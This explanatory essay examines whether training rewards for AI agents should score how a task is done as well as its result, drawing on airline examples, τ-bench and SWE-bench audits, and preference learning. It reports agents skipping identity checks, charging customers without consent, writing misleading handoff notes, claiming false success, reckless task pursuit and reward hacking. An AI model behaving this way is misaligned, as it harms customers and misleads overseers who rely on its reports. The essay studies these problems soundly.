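# Whether AI training should reward how a task is performed as well as whether it is completed

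## Rewarding the result and rewarding the way it was reached

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or changing a booking. Most agents today run on a language model. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. It may score only the result, such as whether the customer's booking changed as requested, or also how the agent reached it. The choice matters because training strengthens whatever behaviour the score favours, including behaviour the developers never considered.

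At each point in a task, the agent is in a situation *s*, which for a language model is roughly everything it has read and written so far, and takes an action *a*. Its policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory, or run, τ is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task. The reward is the number the grader assigns to a run or to single steps within it. The goal of training is to find a policy whose runs earn the most reward on average.

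It gets there by many small adjustments. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, surveys the algorithms, of which the simplest is REINFORCE. After each run it changes the policy by an amount proportional to

(R(τ) − b) · ∇ log π(τ)

The second factor is the direction of change that would make the actions in this run more probable. The bracket sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. R(τ) is the run's reward and b is a baseline. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the baseline is the average reward of several runs at the same task. Training therefore makes every action in a run more likely if the run scored above average and less likely if it scored below, whether or not that action affected the score.

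### What the grader can tell apart

Suppose a customer phones an airline to change a flight, and the airline requires its agent to verify the caller's identity before changing the booking. In run A, the agent verifies the caller and rebooks the flight. In run B, it skips the check and rebooks the flight. In run C, it verifies the caller, finds that it cannot rebook, and says so. In run D, it skips the check and fails to rebook.

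An outcome-based reward depends only on the result of a run, so A and B receive the same reward, as do C and D. A process-sensitive reward can differ between two runs with the same result because of how they reached it. The airline's requirement is an outcome-neutral rule, meaning that breaking it does not determine whether the task counts as completed, so only a process-sensitive reward can depend on whether the agent followed it.

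Suppose the trainer samples exactly these four runs and gives 1 for a rebooked flight and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.5, so training pushes the actions in A and B up by half a unit and those in C and D down by half a unit. The identity check occurs in A and C, so the two pushes cancel and training neither encourages nor discourages it. But checks usually lower the success rate, because some genuine customers forget which email address they booked with. If ten runs with the check succeed seven times and ten runs without it succeed eight times, the average is 0.75. The pushes then add up to −0.5 for checking and +0.5 for skipping the check, so the outcome-based reward unintentionally trains the model to skip it.

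Some widely used test environments grade only the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The shop's rules require the agent to authenticate every customer by email, or by name and postcode, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. That lookup doesn't change the database. The reward depends only on whether the final database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts, so an agent can skip authentication and still earn full marks. Yao and colleagues concede that full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run, since an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. However, this way of grading is fast and needs no human judgement.

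Later audits suggest that runs like B are common. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, gave seven models 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and graded result and process separately. In one example, two agents file the same bank dispute, but only one tells the customer about a written confirmation that the bank requires. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result and 13.8% also passed the process checks. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found violations in 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs, depending on which of three models they examined. They called these runs "corrupt successes". In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs with a perfect reward contained at least one breach of procedure.

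These shares depend heavily on the rulebook. Yu and colleagues fail a run on any adverse finding, however minor. Cao and colleagues count misquoted prices and misread customer wishes along with skipped steps. In *Willful Disobedience*, 449 of 723 violations were cases of sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which few customers would mind. The three audits show that an outcome-based grader accepts many runs that break its own rulebook, but not how many of those runs harmed anyone or whether outcome-based training caused them.

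*The Compliance Gap* (2026) comes closer to that causal claim. When instructed to mask personal data before analysing a file, models skipped the masking in 96% of sessions, even though the task offered no shortcut tool. When instructed to provide a written rationale, they complied in 97%. The paper's explanation is that training on human preferences rewards full explanations but not doing steps in order. This fits the results, but the experiment tested finished models and did not vary their training.

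The definition depends on what counts as the result. In the flight example, the result is only whether the customer's flight changed. If the airline logged every identity check and the grader compared the logs, the check would become part of the result, and an outcome-based reward could depend on it. The definition applies regardless of when the reward is given. A grader that reads the whole transcript and gives a single score at the end is process-sensitive if it can score A and B differently.

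### Ranking the four runs

To put A above B is easy. The customer gets the same flight in both, and A also follows the rule, so anyone who gives the check the slightest weight prefers A. To put C above B is to claim that the check is worth more than the rebooking. Let a rebooking be worth 1 and an identity check λ. Three ways of scoring the runs then give different orders:

| Run | Identity check | Flight rebooked | Result only | Both required | Result plus λ for the check |
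|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| B | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | yes | no | 0 | 0 | λ |
| D | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, A ranks above B for any positive λ, but C ranks above B only when λ is greater than 1, so ranking B and C requires deciding how much the check matters as well as whether it does.

Yu and colleagues define overall success as in the "both required" column, and Cao and colleagues do much the same by multiplying task success by six pass-or-fail checks on conduct. This breaks the tie between A and B but creates another, because B, C and D all score zero. That is acceptable for an audit, where the auditor wants to know how many runs were fully in order. As a training signal, it gives an agent that cannot complete the booking no reason to verify the caller or to be honest about the failure.

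The case for C depends on how the agent behaves in general, not only on this run. An agent that skips the identity check whenever skipping gets the job done will skip it for an impostor too. Although B did better on one call from a genuine customer, its habit may do far more harm over ten thousand calls. This argument is strong for identity checks but weak for a rule like a scripted greeting, which hardly anyone would rank above getting the passenger home. Whether C is better than B therefore depends on the rule.

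It also matters why C failed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for agents that operate web pages. The grader gives a process score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user's goal was met. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full process credit and a failed outcome. The grader forgives obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a sold-out item, and deducts points for avoidable failures, such as giving up after a single attempt. By that standard, C earns its process credit if no seat was available and loses some of it if the agent did not look properly. It also matters that the agent in C admits it failed, because an agent that fails and then claims success leaves the database in the same state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this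 "false success" and distinguishes it from corrupt success because the user does not have the result.

Rewarding an agent for behaving well even when it fails a task can teach it to do nothing. If the reward works by penalising broken rules, the agent can avoid every penalty by not acting. *RLVP* (2026) reports this problem on airline tasks modelled on τ-bench. With generic rules unrelated to what success required, training drove the agent into what the paper calls an "inaction trap". Rules drawn from the airline's own policy avoided the trap, but they did not beat the outcome-only reward on average task score.

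A designer could decline to rank B against C. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) allow for this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where they describe a task as a partial ordering over trajectories, which ranks some runs against each other and may leave other pairs unranked. They want an account of "task" that covers how a goal is reached and also distinguishes between failures. In their example, a robot that walks into a fire and a robot that never moves have both missed the goal, but a designer may well care which happens. A numerical reward gives every run a number, so it can't leave B and C unranked. B must be above C, below it or level with it, and training will act on that ranking even if nobody intended it.

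### Two roles for one reward

Suppose the airline's developers add 0.2 to the reward when the agent verifies the caller, and another 0.2 when it opens the correct reservation. The two bonuses look alike in the code, but they serve different purposes. The first rewards something the airline wants. The second rewards a step the airline doesn't care about in itself. It is there because an agent that starts by trying things at random will seldom complete a rebooking, and it learns sooner if it gets some credit along the way.

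Abel and colleagues call these the two roles of reward, which can either define the task or supply "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn to do it. They credit the distinction to Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), which criticizes the standard practice of using one reward function both to evaluate an agent and to guide it. In Sorg's example, the designer of a chess program wants only wins but may also reward it for capturing the queen, because captures are frequent and wins are rare. A reward for a step helps define the task if the designer would still want the step even when the agent could reach the result just as reliably without it. By this test, the reward for the identity check helps define the task, while the reward for opening the reservation only helps the agent learn.

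Sorg also showed that the reward that best expresses what a designer wants can differ from the reward that best guides the agent. In a small grid world, an agent could eat worms on the spot, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or learn the longer routine of carrying a worm to the water and eating a fish, worth 1. Sorg searched for the reward that, when given to the agent, produced the most value on the designer's own scale. The reward found by search beat the designer's own reward at every training length, even after Sorg tuned the designer's reward by adding a constant. The gap was small in short runs and settled at about 450 points in runs of more than 40,000 steps. Sorg attributes such gains to the agent's limits, since a learner that could already maximise the designer's reward would need no help. Rewards that only guide learning should therefore matter less as agents become better learners,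 but preferences about how a task is done do not become less important in this way, because a very capable agent can skip an identity check as easily as a weak one.

Step rewards can help a model learn to reach a result, or they can reward a way of working that matters in itself, and much confusion comes from applying findings about one role to the other. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from feedback on each step, because the extra data it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. The paper also proves that a policy's advantage function can serve as an ideal step reward. An action's advantage is how much it raises the expected final reward above the policy's average from that point. This result concerns only the first role, helping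 a model reach the result. If an airline agent's final reward counts only rebooked flights, an identity check that does nothing to help the rebooking has an advantage of zero, or less if it sometimes ends the call. Where actions have certain effects, as when a model writes out a proof, the advantages along a run add up to the final reward minus the reward expected at the start. Two runs with the same start and the same result then receive the same total, so a reward given at every step can still be outcome-based.

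Ought, a research organisation, used the terms "process" and "outcome" in 2022 to argue for supervising how AI systems work instead of what they achieve. Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defined the terms for experiments. Outcome-based feedback judges the final answer, and process-based feedback judges every step of the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used "process supervision" and "outcome supervision", also for mathematics, where the two roles are hard to separate because a sound step is both something a teacher wants to see and a help towards the right answer. Wu's survey classifies reward models, which learn to predict human or AI judgements, by how finely they grade. An outcome reward model scores a whole output, and a process reward model scores its steps. This classification does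 not match the definitions above, because a model that scores a whole transcript once may still distinguish A from B.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. It doesn't require intent. Sorg imagines a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing. The car then drives on the hard shoulder because its reward doesn't penalize that. Run B is reward hacking under an outcome-based reward if the airline does want the check.

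An agent can hack an outcome-based reward in two ways. It can reach the real result by a route the designers would reject, as in B, or it can get the grader to credit a result that never happened. The second is a practical worry wherever success is hard to judge, because training on a lenient grader rewards the agent for looking successful. Rosset and colleagues report that two earlier automatic graders for web agents passed at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, while their own grader passed almost none.

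A process-sensitive reward removes the incentive for B but creates other ways to earn reward without doing the task well. A chess program rewarded for capturing the queen may chase it and lose the game. An airline agent with a bonus for verifying callers may ask for the booking email, ignore the answer and carry on. The transcript then shows a check, but the airline is no better protected than it was under B. To catch this, the grader has to look at what the agent did with the caller's reply as well as whether it asked.

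## Why people care how a task is done

People care how a task is done for different reasons. An airline checks identity to stop impostors. A customer may want the agent to ask before it spends her money, and a passenger may want a car to brake early even if braking later would be just as safe. The reasons matter for training because a more thorough measure of results would make some of these preferences redundant but not others.

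### Costs the result leaves out

Every task takes time and money, and an agent can do damage that the grader does not check for. Cao and colleagues, who audited customer-service runs on τ-bench, describe an agent that had to move a simulated customer's Atlanta-to-Philadelphia trip to the next day. It booked the right flights, so the final database matched the expected one and the run earned full reward. But it told the customer that the second flight left at 5 pm, although the booking system listed 11 pm. A real passenger could have waited six hours for it. In another run that earned full reward, the agent opened the wrong booking and discussed it for 16 turns before the customer corrected the mistake.

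People also care how long a task takes. In the same audit, GPT-5 took an average of 147 seconds on an airline task and Mistral-Large-3 took 26, though GPT-5 succeeded more often. Whether the extra success justifies the wait depends on how much customers value their time, but a reward based only on success doesn't account for time at all.

An agent that can reach more systems can do more damage. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had pursued test tasks recklessly, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

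These preferences are about consequences. If a grader could measure every bad effect of an agent's actions and subtract it from the value of the result, it would not need to look at how the agent worked. But designers cannot list all these effects in advance, so they forbid the kinds of action that tend to cause them.

### Permissions and duties to others

Another customer in the audit wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. Mistral-Large-3 quoted a difference of $69 without looking up the fare, and the customer agreed to pay that amount from a gift card. The system then charged $209. Cao and colleagues write that the customer left believing he had paid $69, but their transcript shows the agent mentioning the $209 afterwards. The agent never asked whether he still wanted the upgrade at three times the price. The run still earned full reward because the booking was upgraded, as the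 benchmark required.

The customer might have gladly paid the $209, but he was entitled to decide, and the airline's policy requires explicit confirmation before a charge. Even a more careful account of harm would therefore not fully explain what went wrong. If he had waived that right by asking for the upgrade at any price, nobody would object to the same charge. A grader therefore can't judge the charge from the final balance alone and must also check what the customer agreed to.

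Kimi-K2-Thinking made a milder mistake of this kind. Two customers asked for refunds to a travel certificate, the system rejected the certificate, and the agent put the money on a gift card without asking them. The customers got their refunds, and few people would call this a serious harm, but the agent should have let them decide where the money went.

Some of an agent's duties protect people outside the conversation. For example, an identity check protects the real account holder when an impostor calls. If the agent skipped the check, the account holder could not complain because she would not know about the call, and the impostor would give the agent an excellent rating. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the agent met its duties to others.

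### Method as evidence of quality

Checking a result thoroughly can take more effort than the work itself, so people often judge partly by the method. One customer in the audit asked to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, which the airline's policy did not allow. The agent opened three of his five bookings, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one he meant, and transferred him to a human colleague. Because the agent cancelled nothing, the database matched the expected result and the run earned full reward. Anyone who read the transcript would expect the agent to do worse with the next customer. In mathematics, too, a wrong argument can end in a right answer.

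Knowing how a task was done can help a reviewer estimate the risk of faults that tests miss. Suppose that 2% of code changes that pass their tests have a hidden fault when the work was careful and 20% do when it was careless, and that half of the passing changes come from each. A reviewer who knows only that a change passed should put the chance of a fault at 11%. One who also knows how the programmer worked should put it at 2% or 20%. The method is informative only because the tests are incomplete, and knowing it would add nothing about a change if a better test could find the fault directly.

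Rewarding method on these grounds is therefore a substitute for checking the result better. It is also fragile, because the 2% and 20% figures would no longer hold once careless agents learned to earn the reward by merely looking careful.

The method can also determine what a result is evidence of. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark in which coding agents fix real problems in open-source software. A run scores zero if the grader finds that the agent consulted a source containing the solution, however good the fix is. A company that only wanted the bug fixed might be happy with a copied solution, but the rule makes sense for a benchmark because copying shows little about whether the agent can solve the next problem.

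### Work that other people have to understand

People often have to take over an agent's work or answer for it. In one GPT-5 run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The benchmark gave full reward because the agent had looked her up and left the database unchanged. Cao and colleagues point out that the person taking over could then grant her compensation she wasn't entitled to, because the note looked as if the agent had verified it.

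Programmers have a similar need when they maintain code that someone else wrote. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send every warning message through one new function, which adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to the program's error output. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would with a proper solution. But if a programmer later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line of these longer warnings will go there. The project's maintainer therefore required solutions to use the function consistently in order to pass.

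How much the method matters depends on what happens to the work afterwards. A script that someone will run once and delete doesn't need elegant code, but a library that thousands of other programs rely on does, because its maintainers will have to read and change the code for years.

### The experience of the person served

In some services, how the work is done is a large part of what the customer wants. A taxi passenger who arrives on time after half an hour of hard braking may never use that firm again.

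Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the common assumption that a self-driving car should copy its owner's driving style. Fifteen university students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator, with 14 tasks such as merging, changing lanes and turning at lights. In a later session, they sat as passengers while the simulated car drove through four test situations in four styles: the student's own recorded driving, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style created by the researchers.

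The students did not know their own driving was among the four styles. In pilot sessions, some people had recognised themselves by the jerks from the simulator's oversensitive steering, so the researchers smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery. They scored how defensive each drive was by averaging measures such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in a turn. After each situation, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

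Nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one situation, and the styles they preferred were on average more defensive than the way they drove (p = 0.012). Yet most of them thought they were choosing their own style. In each situation, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, while between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. The defensiveness of the style students took for their own correlated more closely with that of the style they preferred (0.86) than with that of their real driving (0.40).

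The difference was significant in only two of the four situations, a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn at a traffic light. When a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, the students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value implies, because the significance test used about 60 data points from 15 people, and one person's choices are unlikely to be independent of each other. The simulator also did not move, and riders who cannot feel the braking may judge it differently.

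Later work also suggests that no single style suits everyone. *MAVERIC*, which reports two studies with 54 participants in total, found that personality and a high-speed driving style affected how much people preferred a car that drove like them. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* reports that riders who scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability felt least safe in a car that seemed lower in those traits. A car company that simply rewarded defensive driving would please many passengers but annoy some.

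Basu and colleagues' most useful finding for training may be that people don't necessarily want a task done for them the way they do it themselves. A car that learns by imitating its owner will learn how she drives. To find out what she wants as a passenger, the developers have to let her experience different rides and judge them.

### Whether manner is only a fuller outcome

An economist might object that none of these cases separates manner from outcome. The uncomfortable ride, the false note and the unauthorised charge all happened, so a full description of the outcome would include them. On this view, rewarding manner means rewarding an outcome described in more detail.

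In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished a "culmination outcome", which is only the final state, from a "comprehensive outcome", which also includes the process that led to it, such as who made the choice. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she would not rush to take it herself. She would end up in the same chair either way, so the culmination outcomes are the same but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

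Sen argues that such a guest may still be maximising something, if her preferences cover comprehensive outcomes. This requires changing the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume. Suppose she takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the only apple in a bowl of one, because it would be rude to take the last. Her choices are inconsistent if the options are just "apple" and "no apple", but consistent if "an apple" and "the last apple" count as different options.

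As a point about description, the objection succeeds. A run τ is itself something close to a comprehensive outcome, and any reward R(τ) can count as a reward for one. But a grader rarely takes in the whole run. It observes some part or summary of it, g(τ), and calculates the reward from that:

R(τ) = f(g(τ))

Two runs with the same g receive the same reward, whatever function f the designer chooses. On τ-bench, g(τ) consists of the final database and the required facts in the agent's messages. An agent that gets the customer to agree to the correct price of $209 and one that gets him to agree to $69 can leave identical databases, so no choice of f will reward the first agent more. Calling the customer's consent part of the outcome doesn't change training unless the grader also reads the conversation.

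Reading more of each run costs money, because someone has to go through the transcripts or pay for a model to do it, and even a full transcript may not show whether the customer understood the fee. Sen's distinction helps to decide where the effort is worthwhile. A closer inspection of finished code can find a hidden fault, so there a designer can improve the outcome measure and leave the agent's method alone. But inspecting the chairs after the party would not show who had chosen them, and preferences about permission mostly concern facts like this, which the finished product doesn't reveal.

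Sen also observes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A designer faces this problem when they must score runs B and C before the airline has decided how much the identity check is worth.

### Violations in successful customer-service runs

How often a result-only grader misses something that matters is an empirical question. Cao and colleagues tried to answer it for τ-bench with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation, published in March 2026. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and shop task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customers. GPT-5 then served as the judge. It read the company's policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and checked six things:

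- whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were true
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether the prices, dates and other data it quoted matched the system's
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered direct questions

A success with a failure on any of the six counted as corrupt. The success rates before and after removing the corrupt runs were:

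| Model | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violation | Shop, all successes | Shop, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

GPT-5 had the lowest share of corrupt successes, at about 27%, and Mistral-Large-3 had the highest, at 78% on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on success alone but lower once violations counted, so a company choosing by success alone would have picked the model that broke more rules. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but it did so without any violations on only 24%.

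GPT-5 judged its own runs and came out best, which is a reason to suspect bias. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 successful airline runs that it had marked as corrupt. They confirmed 93.8% of the cases for GPT-5, 94.4% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 95.2% for Mistral-Large-3, so there is no sign that GPT-5 flagged other models' runs on weaker evidence. However, they checked only flagged runs, so they would not have found out if GPT-5 had missed more violations in its own runs than in the others'. The evidence that violations are common is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-5 commits fewer of them.

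The models also went wrong in different ways. Among the confirmed airline cases, GPT-5 most often took an action the policy did not allow. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated the policy, for instance by inventing a 48-hour free cancellation window. Mistral-Large-3 most often gave false data, including a flight that did not exist. A developer who penalised such violations in training would need different penalties for each model.

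Some of these runs are better described as failed tasks that the benchmark scored as successes. One customer wanted to move three passengers to business class on a round trip for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral-Large-3 quoted him the price for one passenger as the total for all three, and he accepted. The conversation ended before the model changed the booking. Since the correct response was to make no change, the run earned full reward, although a real customer would have arrived at the airport expecting three business-class seats.

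The manual check also turned up faults in the benchmark. Some task definitions leave out legitimate solutions. The written criteria for a task sometimes allow an action that the database comparison penalises. The program that plays the customer sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent cannot carry it out.

All three faults affected a run in which a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline could not refund. GPT-5 correctly refused, found her a new flight for $186 and got her agreement, but the conversation ended before it booked the flight. The run earned full reward because the database was unchanged. If GPT-5 had made the booking, as the policy allowed, it would have earned nothing. Training on that reward would discourage agents from offering help that the airline permits.

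This kind of audit needs a written policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit cannot detect breaches of the unwritten norms experts follow, and they suggest learning those norms from demonstrations or from people's judgements.

### Code that passes its tests

Software development offers a way to measure unwritten standards, because project maintainers regularly decide whether to accept proposed changes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares such decisions with the results of automated tests. The paper uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an agent changes the code and tests check whether the change solves the problem.

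Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score one could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

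On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment rests on only 47 human-written changes, so the true rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would make the gap about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger figure may partly reflect that person's strictness. Still, the gap appeared in all three projects, and noise in the human baseline could not account for all of it.

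Some of the changes the maintainers rejected did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and the tests were too incomplete to detect this. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers rejected those over the quality of the code, which matters to the people who have to maintain it.

Both sorts of rejection are judgments of the finished change, not strictly of the agent's conduct, because the maintainer knows nothing about the run that produced it. If one agent studied the code carefully and another deleted a colleague's files along the way, but both submitted the same change, the maintainer would treat them alike. A developer could use acceptance by maintainers as an outcome-based reward. It would be a better reward than passing the tests, but it would not make the agent more careful with other people's files.

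Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would remove many of the quality problems.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scores on the tests have risen a great deal since. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026. Part of the rise may be due to the problems or their solutions appearing in training data, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated. The 24-point gap therefore applies to models from 2024 and 2025 and can't be reliably extrapolated to current ones.

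Newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standards into the grading. The coding-agent company Cognition released one, FrontierCode, in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write its 150 tasks and the conditions for accepting a solution. Besides correctness, these can include whether the agent changed only what it needed to. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential condition, including correctness, so a low score may mean that the code was wrong or that it was correct but badly written.

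In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported results for more recent models. On its Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7%, or 33 tasks. All three models solved only 13 tasks in common, while at least one of them solved 55. Each model therefore missed 22 tasks that another solved, which fits METR's caution against treating such failures as a fixed limit on what models can do.

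## How human feedback teaches a preference about manner

A software maintainer can often tell that a change is badly written without being able to list every rule it breaks. Developers can train an agent on a preference like this without writing it down. They show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their answers. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, because training needs more runs than people could read. If people can see how the agent worked when they compare runs, the reward model can learn their preferences about manner as well as results.

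### From choices to a reward

To turn choices into numbers, developers have to assume something about how a judge's choice depends on the reward. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a judge prefers run A to run B, and R is a run's total reward. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Two runs with equal reward each win half the time. A run ahead by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one ahead by 2 wins about 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

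Training fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. After each comparison, it raises the score of the run the judge chose and lowers the score of the other. The lower the probability the model gave that choice, the larger the adjustment. If 88 of 100 judges prefer run A to run B, their choices raise A's score relative to B's, and the other 12 lower it. The two effects balance when the model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred.

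Of the four flight calls, A has both the check and the rebooking, B has only the rebooking, C has only the check, and D has neither. If 88% of judges reading full transcripts prefer A to B, the check is worth ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0, because those calls differ only in the check. If 95% prefer A to C, the rebooking is worth ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The model predicts that B beats C about 72% of the time, although nobody compared them.

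That prediction requires only that each run has a single score. Scoring D as well requires a further assumption, such as that the two values add up. If they do, a check is worth as much in a failed call as in a successful one, and A scores 4.9, B 2.9, C 2.0 and D zero. A judge might value the check less in a failed call, because an impostor who fails to change a booking has done less harm.

When trained on results alone, the agent learned to skip the check, because checking lowered its success rate from 80% to 70%. The learned reward favors checking instead. Runs with the check average 2.0 + 0.7 × 2.9, or about 4.0, and runs without it average 0.8 × 2.9, or about 2.3. Skipping the check would bring a higher average reward only if it raised the success rate by more than about 69 percentage points, for example from 20% to 90%. The airline may or may not want to value the check that highly,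 and nobody asked the judges directly how much it should count.

### What the percentages measure

The figure of 2.0 comes from how often judges chose B, which is an odd way to measure how much a check matters. The 12% who chose B may have overlooked the check or found it annoying. If the airline hired more attentive judges and 99% of them chose A, the learned value of the check would rise to 4.6, even if the new judges thought the check no more important than the first group did. If everyone chose A, no finite value would fit best.

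The results also depend on the assumed error rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. On that assumption, no run can win more than 95% of comparisons. The same answers about the flight calls would then put the check at about 2.5 and give the rebooking no finite value, because 95% is already the maximum. B's predicted share of wins over C would rise from 72% to 95%. A developer who needs to know whether B is better than C should therefore have judges compare B and C directly.

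The judges also have to see the behaviour. If they see only the final booking, A and B look identical, each wins half the time, and the learned value of the check is ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. Christiano and colleagues met this problem with simulated robots. The standard versions of their tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. People can't see torques in a video, so they could not have taught a preference for using less force by watching the clips, even though that preference might be reasonable. The researchers therefore removed the penalty from the tasks.

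### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that an existing method, learning rewards from comparisons, could work with deep neural networks and a modest amount of human time. The agent practised and tried to maximise the reward model's score, while a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from its practice and the reward model learned from the comparisons. The system mostly chose pairs on which several copies of the reward model made different predictions, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

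The researchers first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, it did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

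The researchers then taught behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A robot with two legs learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one. This is the clearest example of a preference about manner, since the robot could have covered the same ground on both legs. In the driving game *Enduro*, the agent learned to stay level with other cars, although players normally score by overtaking them.

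A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that increased with height and some other movements. The robot flipped, but the researchers found the result much less elegant than the backflip learned from human comparisons. They had made those comparisons themselves, so the learned reward had an advantage when they judged elegance.

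Sometimes a preference about manner also helped the agent reach the result. Judges comparing clips of a four-legged robot called Ant were told to put standing upright first and speed second. The robot learned better from their choices than from those of a program that compared clips by the task's true reward.

The short clips are a problem for longer tasks. The researchers instructed judges to consider only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. This makes sense in a shooting game, but a two-second clip of a flight being rebooked doesn't show whether the agent verified the caller five minutes earlier. The researchers learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame of video. Judges need to see most of the transcript to give credit for an identity check, and the reward model needs it too, because a reward computed from the latest step alone could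 not reflect an earlier check.

### Whether judges add up rewards or look at decisions

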